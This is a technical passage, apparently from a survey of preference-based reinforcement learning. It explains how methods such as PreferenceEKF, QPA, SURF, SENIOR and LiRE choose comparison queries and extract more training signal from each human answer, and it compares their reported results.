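where s is their similarity, 1 for identical pairs and close to 0 for very different ones. Two near-copies with scores of 0.71 and 0.70 and a similarity of 0.99 get a weight of 0.005. A pair scoring 0.71 together with a quite different one scoring only 0.40, at a similarity of 0.1, gets 0.080, sixteen times as much. The program builds the batch one pair at a time, always adding the pair that gives the enlarged batch the most weight.

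In the 2024 tests, the team simulated 100 people with different preferences on each of five tasks, using 60 comparisons per person, or 90 on the hardest task. The determinantal method learned fastest on four tasks and successive elimination on the fifth. Greedy selection came last overall. The simulated people never made mistakes, so the tests measured how much redundancy each method avoided but not how well people could answer the questions.

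Choosing questions in batches also reduced waiting time. Searching for the single best question each time took 36 to 146 seconds per question, depending on the task, while every batch method took 3 to 4 seconds. For 60 questions, the wait would be at least 36 minutes with the one-at-a-time method and about 4 with batches. The comparison somewhat favours the batch methods, because they picked from a prepared list while the one-at-a-time method searched through all possible motions. On two tasks this search also worked badly, and the one-at-a-time method learned more slowly per question than the batch methods did.

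Larger batches generally need more comparisons to reach the same accuracy, because the program chooses every pair in a batch before seeing any of the answers. Bıyık and Sadigh prove that a program asking one question at a time needs at most 2.3 times as many questions as the best possible strategy to remove 90% as much volume. With batches of ten, the limit is 23 times, because the proof counts only the top pair in each batch. The other nine normally contribute something, so the actual increase is smaller. Bıyık and colleagues suggest starting with small batches, because early answers change the model most, and increasing the batch size later.

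A program can also miss a good pair by never scoring it. Programs usually rank only a random sample of candidate pairs from recent experience. *UBP2* (2026) instead ranks candidate pairs from across the whole replay buffer.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

All of these rules except uniform sampling depend on the quality of the predictions they use. Disagreement and information gain also need the M models to represent the range of rewards that fit the answers. An ensemble is the simplest way to get such models, and Christiano and colleagues trained each network on its own random resample of the answers. But they and PEBBLE used only three networks, which give a rough estimate of variance, and each extra network adds training time. Driss and colleagues found that the networks can also turn out nearly identical, which makes the information gain close to zero even where the answers leave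 the reward uncertain.

The alternative is to track a posterior, a probability distribution over the network's weights given all the answers. The obstacle is size. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) posterior needs a covariance, a number that records how two weights vary together, for every pair of weights. A small network with two layers of 64 units has 4,096 weights between those layers alone, which means more than 16 million covariances. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reduce this to 40,000 by letting the weights vary only along 200 directions. Their method, PreferenceEKF, works as follows:

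1. Train the network briefly on eight answered comparisons and save its weights at 200 points during training.
2. Compute from these snapshots 200 directions in which the weights moved. Any setting of the network is now θ = Az + θ\*, where θ\* is the last snapshot, A holds the directions and z is a list of 200 numbers.
3. Put a Gaussian distribution over z. After each answer, update it with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method in robotics for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements. The filter moves the mean of z by K(y − p̂), where y is the answer, p̂ the predicted probability and K a gain that is larger when z is more uncertain.
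4. Draw 100 reward models from the distribution, use them to compute the information gain of the candidate pairs, and ask about the best one.

PreferenceEKF was about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks because its filter uses only the latest answer, whereas the ensemble retrains on all of them.

Zhou and Biyik gave each method 60 comparisons after the first eight. They used 12 datasets of recorded behaviour, covering simulated walking robots, a robot hand and mazes, with 12 random seeds for each. A simulated teacher answered the comparisons and made mistakes in roughly 5 to 15% of them. They measured how much probability the reward model gave to the correct answers on 3,000 other pairs, averaged over the course of learning. When both methods chose pairs by information gain, PreferenceEKF beat the ensemble by 0.05 on this measure, a difference far too large to be chance. It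 also stayed ahead when it drew only five models, so the larger number of samples does not explain its lead.

However, choosing the pairs contributed little to this result. PreferenceEKF did only 0.01 better with chosen pairs than with random ones, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time (p = 0.077). The ensemble did 0.12 better with chosen pairs, but PreferenceEKF with random pairs was still about 0.04 ahead of it. PreferenceEKF's advantage therefore comes mainly from learning more from each answer. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the ensemble may fit the first eight answers too closely, which would leave more errors for chosen pairs to correct.

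Adding networks to the ensemble is an inefficient remedy. In a smaller test with three seeds, an ensemble of 75 reached a final log-likelihood of −0.48 (zero would be perfect), hardly better than the −0.52 of an ensemble of five. With 100 networks it reached −0.31, while PreferenceEKF reached −0.22 with five samples. However, PreferenceEKF is sensitive to its noise settings. If the updates are too strong, the model improves for a few questions and then gets worse, and if they are too weak, it hardly learns. Finding good settings takes trial runs, which use up comparisons when the judges are human.

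### When choosing beats chance

The evidence that choosing pairs helps was mixed from the start. Christiano and colleagues used a scripted teacher to repeat their experiments with random pairs instead of those with the most disagreement, averaging five runs on the robot tasks and three on the Atari games. Choosing by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. They described the rule as a crude approximation and named the expected value of information as the better target.

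Lee and colleagues compared uniform sampling, disagreement and entropy within PEBBLE. On Quadruped, both uncertainty-based rules beat uniform sampling over ten runs. On Walker and Cheetah, which they consider simpler, neither rule improved on uniform sampling. One explanation is that on an easy task almost any pair of clips is informative enough to train the reward model, so selecting pairs adds little.

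*LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several teachers with different preferences, selected the most uncertain pairs, measured by entropy, from a pool ten times as large as needed. This was modestly better than uniform sampling, and the amount of behaviour shown in each comparison mattered more. Longer clips take people longer to judge, though, so counting comparisons overstates how much human time they save.

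Some of these disappointing results may be due to the rule used to choose pairs rather than to choosing them at all. Zhou and Biyik tried three rules with PreferenceEKF, ensembles and three other ways of estimating uncertainty. Information gain worked best overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy. It was also the only rule with which all five methods at least roughly matched their results with random pairs. With disagreement, PreferenceEKF did much worse than with random pairs on two of the 12 tasks. The 2017 and 2021 experiments tested only disagreement and entropy.

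But even choosing pairs by information gain didn't help when people gave the answers. Zhou and Biyik repeated the test with preference labels from crowd workers, using five seeds per task, and none of the five methods did better with chosen pairs than with random ones. All five also predicted the workers' answers poorly. Zhou and Biyik think this is probably because the workers wanted different things, while each method learns a single reward. A project with one consistent judge might do better, but the only evidence for that in these tests comes from the simulated teacher in the main experiments.

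Zhou and Biyik then used the reward models from the main experiments to train agents on the recorded behaviour. The agents performed about equally well whichever method had produced the reward and whether the pairs were chosen or random, even though the reward models had differed clearly in how well they predicted preferences. Training on recordings may understate the differences, because an agent that learns from recordings of experts can do well by copying them and largely ignoring the reward. Still, the result fits the definition of the expected value of information, under which an answer that makes the reward model more accurate has no value if the agent would have behaved the same way without it.

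## Asking about behaviour that matters to the agent and that a person can judge

A more accurate reward model may not help the agent if the improvement is only in judging behaviour the agent no longer produces. PEBBLE picks pairs from the whole replay buffer, and late in training much of that buffer comes from earlier, worse versions of the policy. If a robot has learned to walk and now has to learn to run, comparing two ways of falling over may correct a large error in the reward model without helping the robot, which no longer falls over. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this mismatch between the pairs and the current policy explains why carefully chosen pairs often do hardly better than random ones.

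### Questions about places the agent has left

Hu and colleagues first show the problem in an open square, where an agent must reach a distant goal as fast as it can. The teacher made eight comparisons in total, each between two five-step segments. When PEBBLE chose pairs at random or by ensemble disagreement, the segments often lay away from the agent's current paths. The agent learned considerably faster when the pairs came from its latest segments.

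They then calculated, for each question in three simulated walking and running tasks, how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the chosen segments. The likelihood was low for PEBBLE's segments. Choosing pairs from recent behaviour instead, with nothing else changed, raised both the likelihood and the agent's return.

Hu and colleagues also give a bound that helps to explain this. Let ε be the reward model's average error on the states and actions that the policy visits, α the critic's own average error there, and γ the discount factor. Then

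average error in the estimated value of the policy ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α.

With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step adds at most 1 to the error in value. Reward errors in states the policy never visits do not appear in the formula. But the bound only covers the error in evaluating the current policy. To improve, the agent has to try actions it doesn't yet take, and the rewards for those matter too.

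### Asking about recent behaviour

Their remedy, QPA, makes two main changes to PEBBLE:

- The program keeps a small store of the latest episodes, ten on most tasks and 30 or 60 on robot-arm tasks, and draws pairs from it at random. It needs only one reward model, because it doesn't measure disagreement.
- While people are still answering questions, half of the experience that trains the critic comes from this store and half from the whole replay buffer. The critic therefore gets more practice where the reward model has the most recent answers.

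QPA also trains the reward model on shorter pairs cut from each judged pair, and this technique works with any way of choosing questions. The table gives average returns over five runs with a scripted teacher.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | QPA | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 60 | 301 | 529 | 812 |
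| Cheetah, running | 140 | 499 | 648 | 812 |
| Quadruped, running | 600 | 167 | 404 | 660 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |

On Walker and Cheetah, QPA with 60 comparisons did better than PEBBLE with 140 or 150. On Quadruped, QPA needed 600 comparisons to match PEBBLE with 1,000. Some of this reduction comes from the extra training pairs. But when Hu and colleagues added the parts one at a time, asking about recent behaviour helped on its own, and the full result required combining it with the mixed replay.

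The evidence for robot arms is much weaker. On three Meta-World tasks, QPA beat PEBBLE by only 5 to 7 percentage points, while the standard deviations were mostly around 40 points. In *SENIOR*'s experiments, QPA only matched PEBBLE's average of 53%. It was ahead on Door Lock (90% against 82%) and far behind on Window Close (26% against 60%). One possible reason is that every clip of a walking robot shows how well it walks, whereas an arm's recent clips may never include the object it is supposed to move.

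In a small human test on Cheetah, two people gave 100 answers and QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. The judges could skip pairs they found too hard, and skipped pairs didn't count towards the 100. The test therefore doesn't show how much time they spent on pairs they skipped.

Recency is also a rough measure of relevance, since an old episode may show exactly what the current policy would do. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, measure relevance directly. For an episode τ with states s and actions a, they compute

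O(τ) = Σ log π(a | s),

the log-probability that the current policy π would take all of the episode's actions. They subtract the average over the replay buffer and divide by the standard deviation. An episode two standard deviations above average is twice as likely to supply clips as one that is one above, and episodes below average supply none. From the resulting pairs the program drops those on which all reward models favour the same clip, then ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability and removes near-copies. Feng and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on walking and robot-arm tasks with the same number of comparisons or fewer, and each of the three steps contributed.

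### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Even a question about relevant behaviour can have no value to the agent. Take a delivery robot that can go straight down a corridor, make a detour or wait. Two reward functions fit the answers so far equally well:

| | Straight | Detour | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Reward B | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Asking whether a detour is better than waiting distinguishes well between rewards A and B. The person picks the detour with probability 0.88 under A and 0.12 under B, and the information gain is 0.47 bits. But the robot goes straight under either reward, so the answer doesn't change what it does.

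Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, avoid such questions by letting the designer define when two rewards count as the same. Let f(w, w′) measure how well the behaviour under rewards w and w′ agrees. The score of a question is

Σ over answers q of E[ P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′) ] / E[ P(q | w) ],

where E averages over rewards drawn independently from those that still fit the answers. The score is the agreement to expect between two such rewards once the person has answered.

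For the robot, f is 1 if two rewards have the same best action and 0 otherwise. A and B have the same best action, so the score is 1 for every possible question and none is worth asking. If the robot will instead work in a building where the corridor is blocked, the best action is a detour under A and waiting under B. Two rewards drawn at random then have the same best action half the time before the question and 79% of the time after it (0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79). The information gain is still 0.47 bits, but the answer now helps the robot choose between the detour and waiting.

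Ellis and colleagues tried finer measures of agreement between two rewards, based on whether they predict the same answers, whether they give similar weight to the same behaviours, and how far apart they are when changes that don't affect the best policy are ignored. They compared the resulting questions with those chosen by information gain in three settings. The first used artificial behaviours described by 15 features. In the second, they learned a reward for where a simulated robot arm should hold a spoon for a patient, then used it with a different model of arm. In the third, they learned a reward from comparisons of comments on a Reddit forum for veterinary questions and tested it on a philosophy forum. The new questions gave better-aligned rewards in all three settings, by up to 85%.

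In every setting, though, the learned reward had to work in a different environment from the one where the program asked its questions, and only the new method had examples from that second environment. Those examples may account for much of the gain. The team also simulated the answers and scored the learned rewards without training agents on them. The method needs to compare a sample of plausible rewards, which is practical when the reward is a weighted sum of 15 features. Ellis and colleagues leave rewards represented by large neural networks to future work.

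An earlier method picks the two plausible rewards for which acting on the wrong one would reduce performance the most, and shows the person the best behaviour under each. The comparison bears directly on how the agent should act, but the program has to work out the best behaviour for every reward it considers. *OPRIDE* (2026) applies the idea to recorded behaviour, choosing questions that help identify the best policy rather than the reward.

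### Pairs that a person can tell apart

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists ease of answering among the criteria for choosing questions. Choosing by ensemble disagreement tends to work against this criterion because it favours closely matched pairs. Suppose two reward models estimate the reward gap between two clips, one 1 too high and the other 1 too low. If the true gap is 0, their predicted probabilities that a person prefers the first clip are 0.73 and 0.27, with a variance of 0.053. If the true gap is 4, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, and the variance is only 0.0004. The tied pair scores more than a hundred times as high because the logistic curve is steepest in the middle, where errors of the same size change the probability most. Mu and colleagues prove an approximate general version of this result for reward models with equally large random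 errors.

They also tested it with a simulated teacher that can't tell two behaviours apart when their returns are close. On Cheetah, the teacher could distinguish 33% of the pairs chosen by disagreement, and on a running Walker 24%. The team's own score multiplies two terms,

(1 + difference in expected return) × (1 + disagreement),

each scaled so that the difference and the disagreement run from 0 to 1. A pair with 0.5 on both gets 2.25, slightly more than the 2 of a pair that is perfect on one and has nothing of the other. This raised the shares to 48% and 46%. On two Quadruped tasks the improvement was only 2 to 3 percentage points.

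*SENIOR* judges ease from the motion itself. It draws random pairs from the replay buffer and filters them in two steps:

1. Keep the pairs with the most movement. The program estimates how densely the gripper's positions cluster within each clip. An arm that stays in one spot has a high density, so the program keeps the 30% of pairs with the lowest totals.
2. Of these, choose the pairs whose clips move in the most different directions. The program finds the main direction of each clip and multiplies the two as vectors, which gives 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. (The standard calculation finds a line without saying which way along it the arm moved, so the program needs a rule for the sign.)

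The program scales the exploration bonus described earlier to a range of 0 to 1 and adds it to the learned reward, with a weight that starts at 0.1 and shrinks during training. *SENIOR* describes the bonus as leading the agent to preferred positions, although the formula counts every judged clip, whether or not it was preferred.

On the six simulated Meta-World tasks, the strongest version of *SENIOR* reached an average success rate of 97%, compared with 54% for MRN, the method it builds on. MRN also adjusts the reward model according to how well the critic fits people's choices. On Door Lock, *SENIOR* came close to 100% with 250 comparisons, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Removing either the selection or the bonus lowered the results, but each on its own still beat MRN.

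The team then retrained the agents in simulations adjusted to match a real workspace and ran them on a physical arm without further training. Each figure comes from 20 attempts by a method's best policy.

| Real task | PEBBLE | QPA | Best other method | *SENIOR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | 50% | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| Door Close | 45% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Box Open | 30% | 35% | 55% | 90% |
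| Box Close | 10% | 35% | 35% | 60% |

QPA and *SENIOR* had both succeeded every time on Door Open in simulation, so the difference between them appeared only on the real arm. Some of that difference may be luck, because the comparison used only one policy per method.

In all of these experiments, a scripted teacher answered the questions in place of a person. It makes no mistakes, so easier pairs can't have made its answers more accurate. *SENIOR*'s gains must come from something else. Perhaps clips with more movement are more useful for training the reward model.

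Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with people in *CLARIFY*, using recorded behaviour. A network maps each clip to a point in space. Training moves two clips apart if the judge could choose between them and closer together if the judge skipped the pair. The program then favours new pairs at distances where choices have outnumbered skips, and picks among these by disagreement. In three runs of a walking task, with 100 answers per run, people could judge 63% of the pairs and judged 87% of those correctly, compared with 53% and 67% when pairs were picked by disagreement alone. This gave about 55 correct answers per 100 questions instead of 36, and the agent's return was 421 instead of 266.

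A program can tell the person what to look at instead of searching for pairs that differ in every visible way. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from a person's demonstrations, for example of carrying a mug of coffee past a laptop and a colleague. An earlier method identifies which features the person handled consistently in the demonstrations and which they neglected. The program keeps what it learned about the consistent features, discards its estimates for the neglected ones, and chooses questions by information gain. The questions then mostly concern the neglected features, such as distance to the colleague, and the program shows a short message asking the person to focus on them.

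With few questions, the corrected starting point improved results in simulation by up to 30.8%. In a user study, the corrected starting point and the messages each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. The method requires a list of features that people can recognise. Focused answers also reveal little about trade-offs. If people ignore the laptop when they answer, their choices don't directly show how much closer the arm may move to the laptop to stay clear of the colleague.

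### When a remedy goes too far

Asking only about recent behaviour works poorly when that behaviour is all alike. Hu and colleagues found that shrinking the store of recent behaviour from ten episodes to five did not always help, probably because the clips became too similar. In the maze experiment of Driss and colleagues, QPA kept selecting paths into the same dead end. But adding old behaviour can also hurt. Performance on walking and running tasks fell when Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole replay buffer.

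Easy questions can be just as unhelpful. When Mu and colleagues chose only the pairs that looked clearest, success fell from 78% to 61% on one robot-arm task and from 68% to 49% on another, probably because the questions became too similar. *SENIOR*'s filter could also be a problem in tasks that require holding still, since it would tend to discard the clips that show success.

The data from a run can reveal each of these problems:

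- **Questions about abandoned behaviour.** Compute the average log-probability per step that the current policy gives to the actions in the chosen clips, and do the same for clips from the last few episodes. If the chosen clips score below nearly all the fresh ones, use a smaller store. Compare only values from the same policy, because they shift as the policy becomes more decisive.
- **Recent behaviour that is too uniform.** In about one question in twenty, pair a recent clip with an older one. If judges skip pairs of recent clips much more often than these mixed pairs, enlarge the store or train several agents. If they often prefer the older clip, the agent is getting worse.
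- **Questions that are too easy.** Before training on an answer, record the probability that the reward model gave to it. An answer predicted with well-founded 90% confidence carries 0.47 bits on average, and one predicted with 99% confidence carries 0.08. If judges skip almost nothing and the model gave nearly all their choices at least 90%, put more weight on disagreement and accept a few more skips.

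## Getting more training signal from each answer

People judge only a small part of what the agent does, however well the program chooses its questions, and the rest collects in the replay buffer. Several methods also train the reward model on this unjudged behaviour, or derive more training pairs from the answers people have already given. All their information about the person's wishes still comes from those answers, at most one bit from each, so they rely on an added assumption, for example that a person would judge a slightly shorter clip the same way. The assumption lets one answer shape the reward for more behaviour, but if it is false, it spreads errors just as widely.

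### Labels from the reward model itself

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, use the reward model to answer questions that no person has seen. Researchers call such answers pseudo-labels. SURF changes only how PEBBLE trains its reward model, and each training step works as follows:

1. Draw. The program takes a batch of pairs that people have judged and four times as many random pairs that nobody has judged.
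2. Label. For each unjudged pair, the reward model predicts which clip a person would prefer, and the program records the likelier one as the answer.
3. Filter. The program keeps a pseudo-label only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold τ, which is 0.99 on most tasks and 0.999 on three of them.
4. Crop and train. The program cuts a random stretch of 45 to 55 steps from each 60-step clip and trains on these shorter clips, with the label of the full pair. The two clips in a pair get the same length but can start at different points.

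The loss for one judged and one unjudged pair is

loss = CE(judged pair, person's answer) + λ × [confidence > τ] × CE(unjudged pair, pseudo-label),

where CE is the usual cross-entropy, the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and λ is 1.

With 400 answers from a scripted teacher, SURF averaged a success rate of about 100% over five runs on Window Open, a robot-arm task, while PEBBLE averaged about 50%. PEBBLE had needed 2,500 answers, about six times as many, to do as well as training on the true reward. On a walking task, SURF's advantage was largest with 50 or 100 answers.

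### What a 99% label can teach

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a confidence of p corresponds to a gap of ln(p / (1 − p)) between the two clips' total rewards. A threshold of 0.99 requires a gap of ln 99 = 4.6, and 0.999 requires ln 999 = 6.9. The reward model scores each step between −1 and 1, so over 60 steps one clip can reach a gap of 4.6 by averaging only 0.08 more per step than the other.

A label that the model already predicts with 99% confidence barely changes the model's prediction for that pair. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has size 1 − p, which is at most 0.01 at the lower threshold and 0.001 at the higher one. For a human answer that the model couldn't predict at all, the slope is 0.5, at least 50 or 500 times as large. The program also recomputes the pseudo-labels at every training step, so they always match the model's current prediction.

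Cropping makes the slope larger. If the better clip's lead of 4.6 is spread evenly over its 60 steps, a 45-step crop keeps three quarters of it. The gap falls to 3.4, the predicted probability falls to 0.97, and the slope triples to 0.03. The effect is much stronger when the lead comes from a single moment. Suppose the better clip shows a gripper grasping a handle within the first ten steps, and the model scores the two clips equally after that. A crop that starts at step 16 leaves out the grasp, so the model predicts 0.5 for the shortened pair, although the same clip is still labelled as better. The slope is then 0.5, as for a fresh human answer, and training raises the scores of the steps that follow the grasp.

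This is useful if holding the handle is also good. If the remaining steps are no better than those of the other clip, the label is wrong for the crop. One human answer gives 1,441 cropped pairs at these settings, but they overlap so heavily that they are far less useful than 1,441 separate answers.

When Park and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the walking task, with 100 answers, pseudo-labels alone improved PEBBLE considerably. They would have done almost nothing without cropping if the slopes were the whole explanation. Cropping alone also helped, and the combination worked best. Two robot-arm tasks showed the same pattern.

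One possible reason is that human answers also have little effect once the model fits them. When the model predicts them with 99% confidence, their slopes are also 0.01, and there are four unjudged pairs for each judged one. The optimiser, Adam, also rescales its steps, so gradients that are small throughout can still move the weights. The many small gradients then widen the reward differences between behaviours that the model already ranks confidently. Because all predictions share the same weights, less certain pairs change too.

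The settings matter fairly little, within limits. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 hurt performance, and so did training on seven unjudged pairs for each judged one, though only slightly. Adding random noise to the states instead of cropping made the results worse than PEBBLE's.

### Learning what actions lead to

Behaviour that no one has judged also shows how the environment responds to actions, which a program can learn without guessing what a person would prefer. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) uses this behaviour to train most of the reward network before people's answers come in. The network encodes a state and an action as a list of numbers, and a simple predictor uses this code to predict the code of the next state. The program trains this part on every step in the replay buffer and repeats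 the training before each batch of questions. A single linear layer on top turns the code into a reward and learns from the human answers.

Actions with similar outcomes tend to get similar codes. If two different leg movements both make a robot stumble, one answer about a stumble can lower the reward for both. The predictions only shape the codes from which the network computes the reward. The agent doesn't use the predictions to plan.

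Metcalf and colleagues tried two ways of training the predictor. The distillation version trains the predicted code to point in the same direction as the actual one. The contrastive version trains the predictor to pick out the true next state from a batch of states. The distillation version collapsed on robot-arm tasks. Collapse is a known risk of this kind of training, because a network can make prediction trivial by giving every state the same code. The contrastive version is partly protected, because the predictor couldn't pick out the right state if all the codes were identical.

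### Checking the reward against the critic

The critic's estimates of future reward offer another way to use the answers. A good reward should produce a critic whose estimates agree with people's choices. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Reward-Net*, turn this into a training signal. They put the critic's estimate Q for the first step of each clip in place of the clip's total reward:

P(A preferred to B) = exp Q(A's first step) / (exp Q(A's first step) + exp Q(B's first step)).

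At regular intervals, the program then goes through these steps:

1. Copy the critic and train the copy for one step on rewards from the current reward model.
2. Use the copy to predict the human answers, and compute the cross-entropy loss.
3. Work out how a small change in each reward would have changed this loss, by differentiating back through the training step, and adjust the reward model to lower it.
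4. Train the real critic and the policy on the new rewards.

Step 3 raises the reward for a stored step if a higher critic estimate for it would have improved the predictions, so the answers can change rewards for behaviour that did not appear in any judged clip. The reward model also continues to train on the answers as usual.

The formula is the weak point because it relies on the critic's estimate of what the current policy will earn from a state onwards, whereas the person judged what happened in the clip. If two clips start with the same state and action, the formula gives each a probability of one half, even if the robot falls over a moment later in one of them. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 50-step clips, 60% of the weight in the critic's estimate falls on rewards after the clip ends. Metcalf and colleagues raise the related concern that the method may let the policy bias the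 reward that is supposed to guide it.

Liu and colleagues found that their method clearly outperformed PEBBLE and SURF when there were few answers, such as 100 on Walker, over ten runs with a scripted teacher. The gap narrowed as the number of answers rose to 2,000. The critic's estimates were only slightly more accurate than PEBBLE's, with an average squared error of 0.48 against 0.52 on Door Open, a difference well within the variation between runs.

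*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) also adjusts the reward based on its consequences, but it takes the segments for comparison from the policy that the reward produces. The method therefore has to account for how changing the reward would change the behaviour people judge.

### The three methods on the same tasks

Metcalf and colleagues ran all three methods on top of PEBBLE, with ten runs each and a scripted teacher that makes no mistakes. The table gives the return as a fraction of what an agent trained on the true reward earned, averaged over all of training, so it reflects both learning speed and final performance.

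| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | SURF | Meta-Reward-Net | Dynamics-aware, contrastive | Dynamics-aware, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
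| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.49 | collapsed |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.65 | collapsed |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.21 | collapsed |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.47 | collapsed |

Standard deviations are mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, so small differences mean little. With 50 answers, SURF helped all three walking and running robots. With 500, though, its result on Cheetah hardly improved, and PEBBLE overtook it. Liu and colleagues found SURF and PEBBLE about equal on the same three robots, so the sixfold saving on Window Open is not typical.

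The dynamics-aware reward did best overall on these robots, but not by as much as the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says it performed as well with 50 answers as existing methods did with 500. In the table, this holds against PEBBLE on Quadruped but not on Walker or Cheetah. The abstract also reports 83% of the true-reward performance on Quadruped, but the table lists that figure under Meta-Reward-Net and gives 65% for the better dynamics-aware version.

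Meta-Reward-Net's good results on Quadruped did not extend to robot arms. It did slightly worse than PEBBLE on Button Press and only marginally better than PEBBLE in the *SENIOR* experiments.

### Ranked lists

If a person prefers clip C to B and B to A, the program can conclude without asking that they prefer C to A, assuming their preferences are transitive. Randomly chosen pairs rarely allow such conclusions because they seldom share a clip. To use transitivity, the program has to show the same clip in more than one comparison.

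*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of getting more than one ranked pair from each answer. In the sequential version, the person compares each new clip with the one before it, which gives 1.39 pairs per answer on average. In the root version, the person compares each new clip with the best so far. If the new clip wins, it also ranks above every clip the previous best had beaten, and the average approaches 2 pairs per answer as the number of clips grows.

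A full ranking gives more pairs. The program inserts each new clip into an ordered list by binary search, first comparing it with the middle clip and then searching the upper or lower half. Inserting the second clip takes 1 comparison, the third and fourth take up to 2 each, the fifth to eighth up to 3, and the ninth and tenth up to 4. Ten clips therefore need at most

1 + 2 × 2 + 4 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 25 comparisons,

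and the finished list yields 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 ordered pairs. These are worth much less than 45 separate answers. All 45 follow from a single ordering of ten clips, which holds just under 22 bits, so the list contains no more information than 25 answers can carry.

The reward model benefits from seeing each clip in many pairs. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this reveals how strongly a person prefers one clip to another. If A ranks below B and B below C, the gap between A and C must be larger than the gap between A and B or between B and C. Their method, LiRE, builds lists by binary search and produced about 11 training pairs per answer. Both papers call this ratio feedback efficiency, but it measures the number of training pairs per answer, not performance. LiRE also covers fewer clips, about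 240 with 500 answers, while separate pairs would cover 1,000.

LiRE also changes the preference formula to R(A) / (R(A) + R(B)), with positive rewards, so that the predicted preference depends on the ratio of the rewards instead of their difference. Choi and colleagues tested the two changes separately, using recorded behaviour, 500 answers from a scripted teacher and six runs.

| Training method | Box Close | Dial Turn | Lever Pull |
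|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs, usual formula | 10% | 50% | 51% |
| Ranked lists, usual formula | 23% | 66% | 58% |
| Separate pairs, ratio formula | 11% | 77% | 70% |
| Ranked lists, ratio formula | 52% | 79% | 96% |

Lists helped with either formula, but on Dial Turn nearly all the gain came from the choice of formula. On two tasks where the team varied list length, one list of 500 answers did better than five lists of 100, despite covering fewer clips.

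Lists also did well in small tests with people. One of the researchers gave 200 answers for each method on a button-pressing task. With the ratio formula, the success rate was 43% with separate pairs, 74% with the sequential method and 91% with LiRE. Hwang and colleagues had five people train a running robot with 200 answers each. The root version did 48% better than separate pairs, and participants in the wider study of 35 rated it 3.9 out of 5 for satisfaction, against 2.2. They found it convenient to compare each clip with their favourite. Each comparison may also be faster because they already know one of the two clips, but a count of comparisons doesn't show this.

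### One wrong answer in a list

A wrong answer can affect many pairs in a ranked list, but only one when pairs are compared separately. Suppose nine clips are in the right order and the tenth is better than all of them. The person first compares it with the fifth clip and presses the wrong key. The program then searches the lower half, where the new clip wins every comparison, and places it just below the fifth, so it ranks below five clips that it should beat. One wrong answer out of 25 has reversed 5 of the 45 pairs, or 11%.

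Mistakes this large should be less common than mistakes between similar clips, which move a clip only a place or two. Even when Choi and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the answers at random, regardless of how much the clips differed, LiRE lost less performance than training on separate pairs did. On Lever Pull, LiRE did better with 30% of the answers flipped than separate pairs did with none flipped. Each clip appears in many pairs, so the correct pairs may outweigh the wrong ones.

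Ties are a less obvious problem, because LiRE assumes that if A ties with B and B with C, then A ties with C. The scripted teacher in the main experiments called a tie when two returns were within 12.5 of each other. Given returns of 0, 10 and 20, it would call a tie between the first two and between the last two, but would prefer the third to the first. If LiRE puts all three in one group, it trains on a tie between the first and third that the teacher would not have given.

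Transitivity seems a reasonable assumption for a single consistent judge, since Xing found little circularity even in votes pooled from many people. Lists are harder to share among judges because each question depends on the previous answer, so several people can't extend the same list at once. They could each build their own, but an agent trained on all the lists would then have to fit several people's different tastes at once.

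A program can also ask people to rank several clips at once. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) found that ranking three options improved the learned reward about as much as choosing a favourite from five. This is plausible because a ranking of three has 6 possible orderings and so carries at most 2.6 bits, while a choice among five carries at most 2.3 bits. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) proves that longer rankings can reduce the number of questions needed, which earlier theory had failed to show. But ranking several clips takes longer than choosing between two, so asking fewer questions may not save human time.

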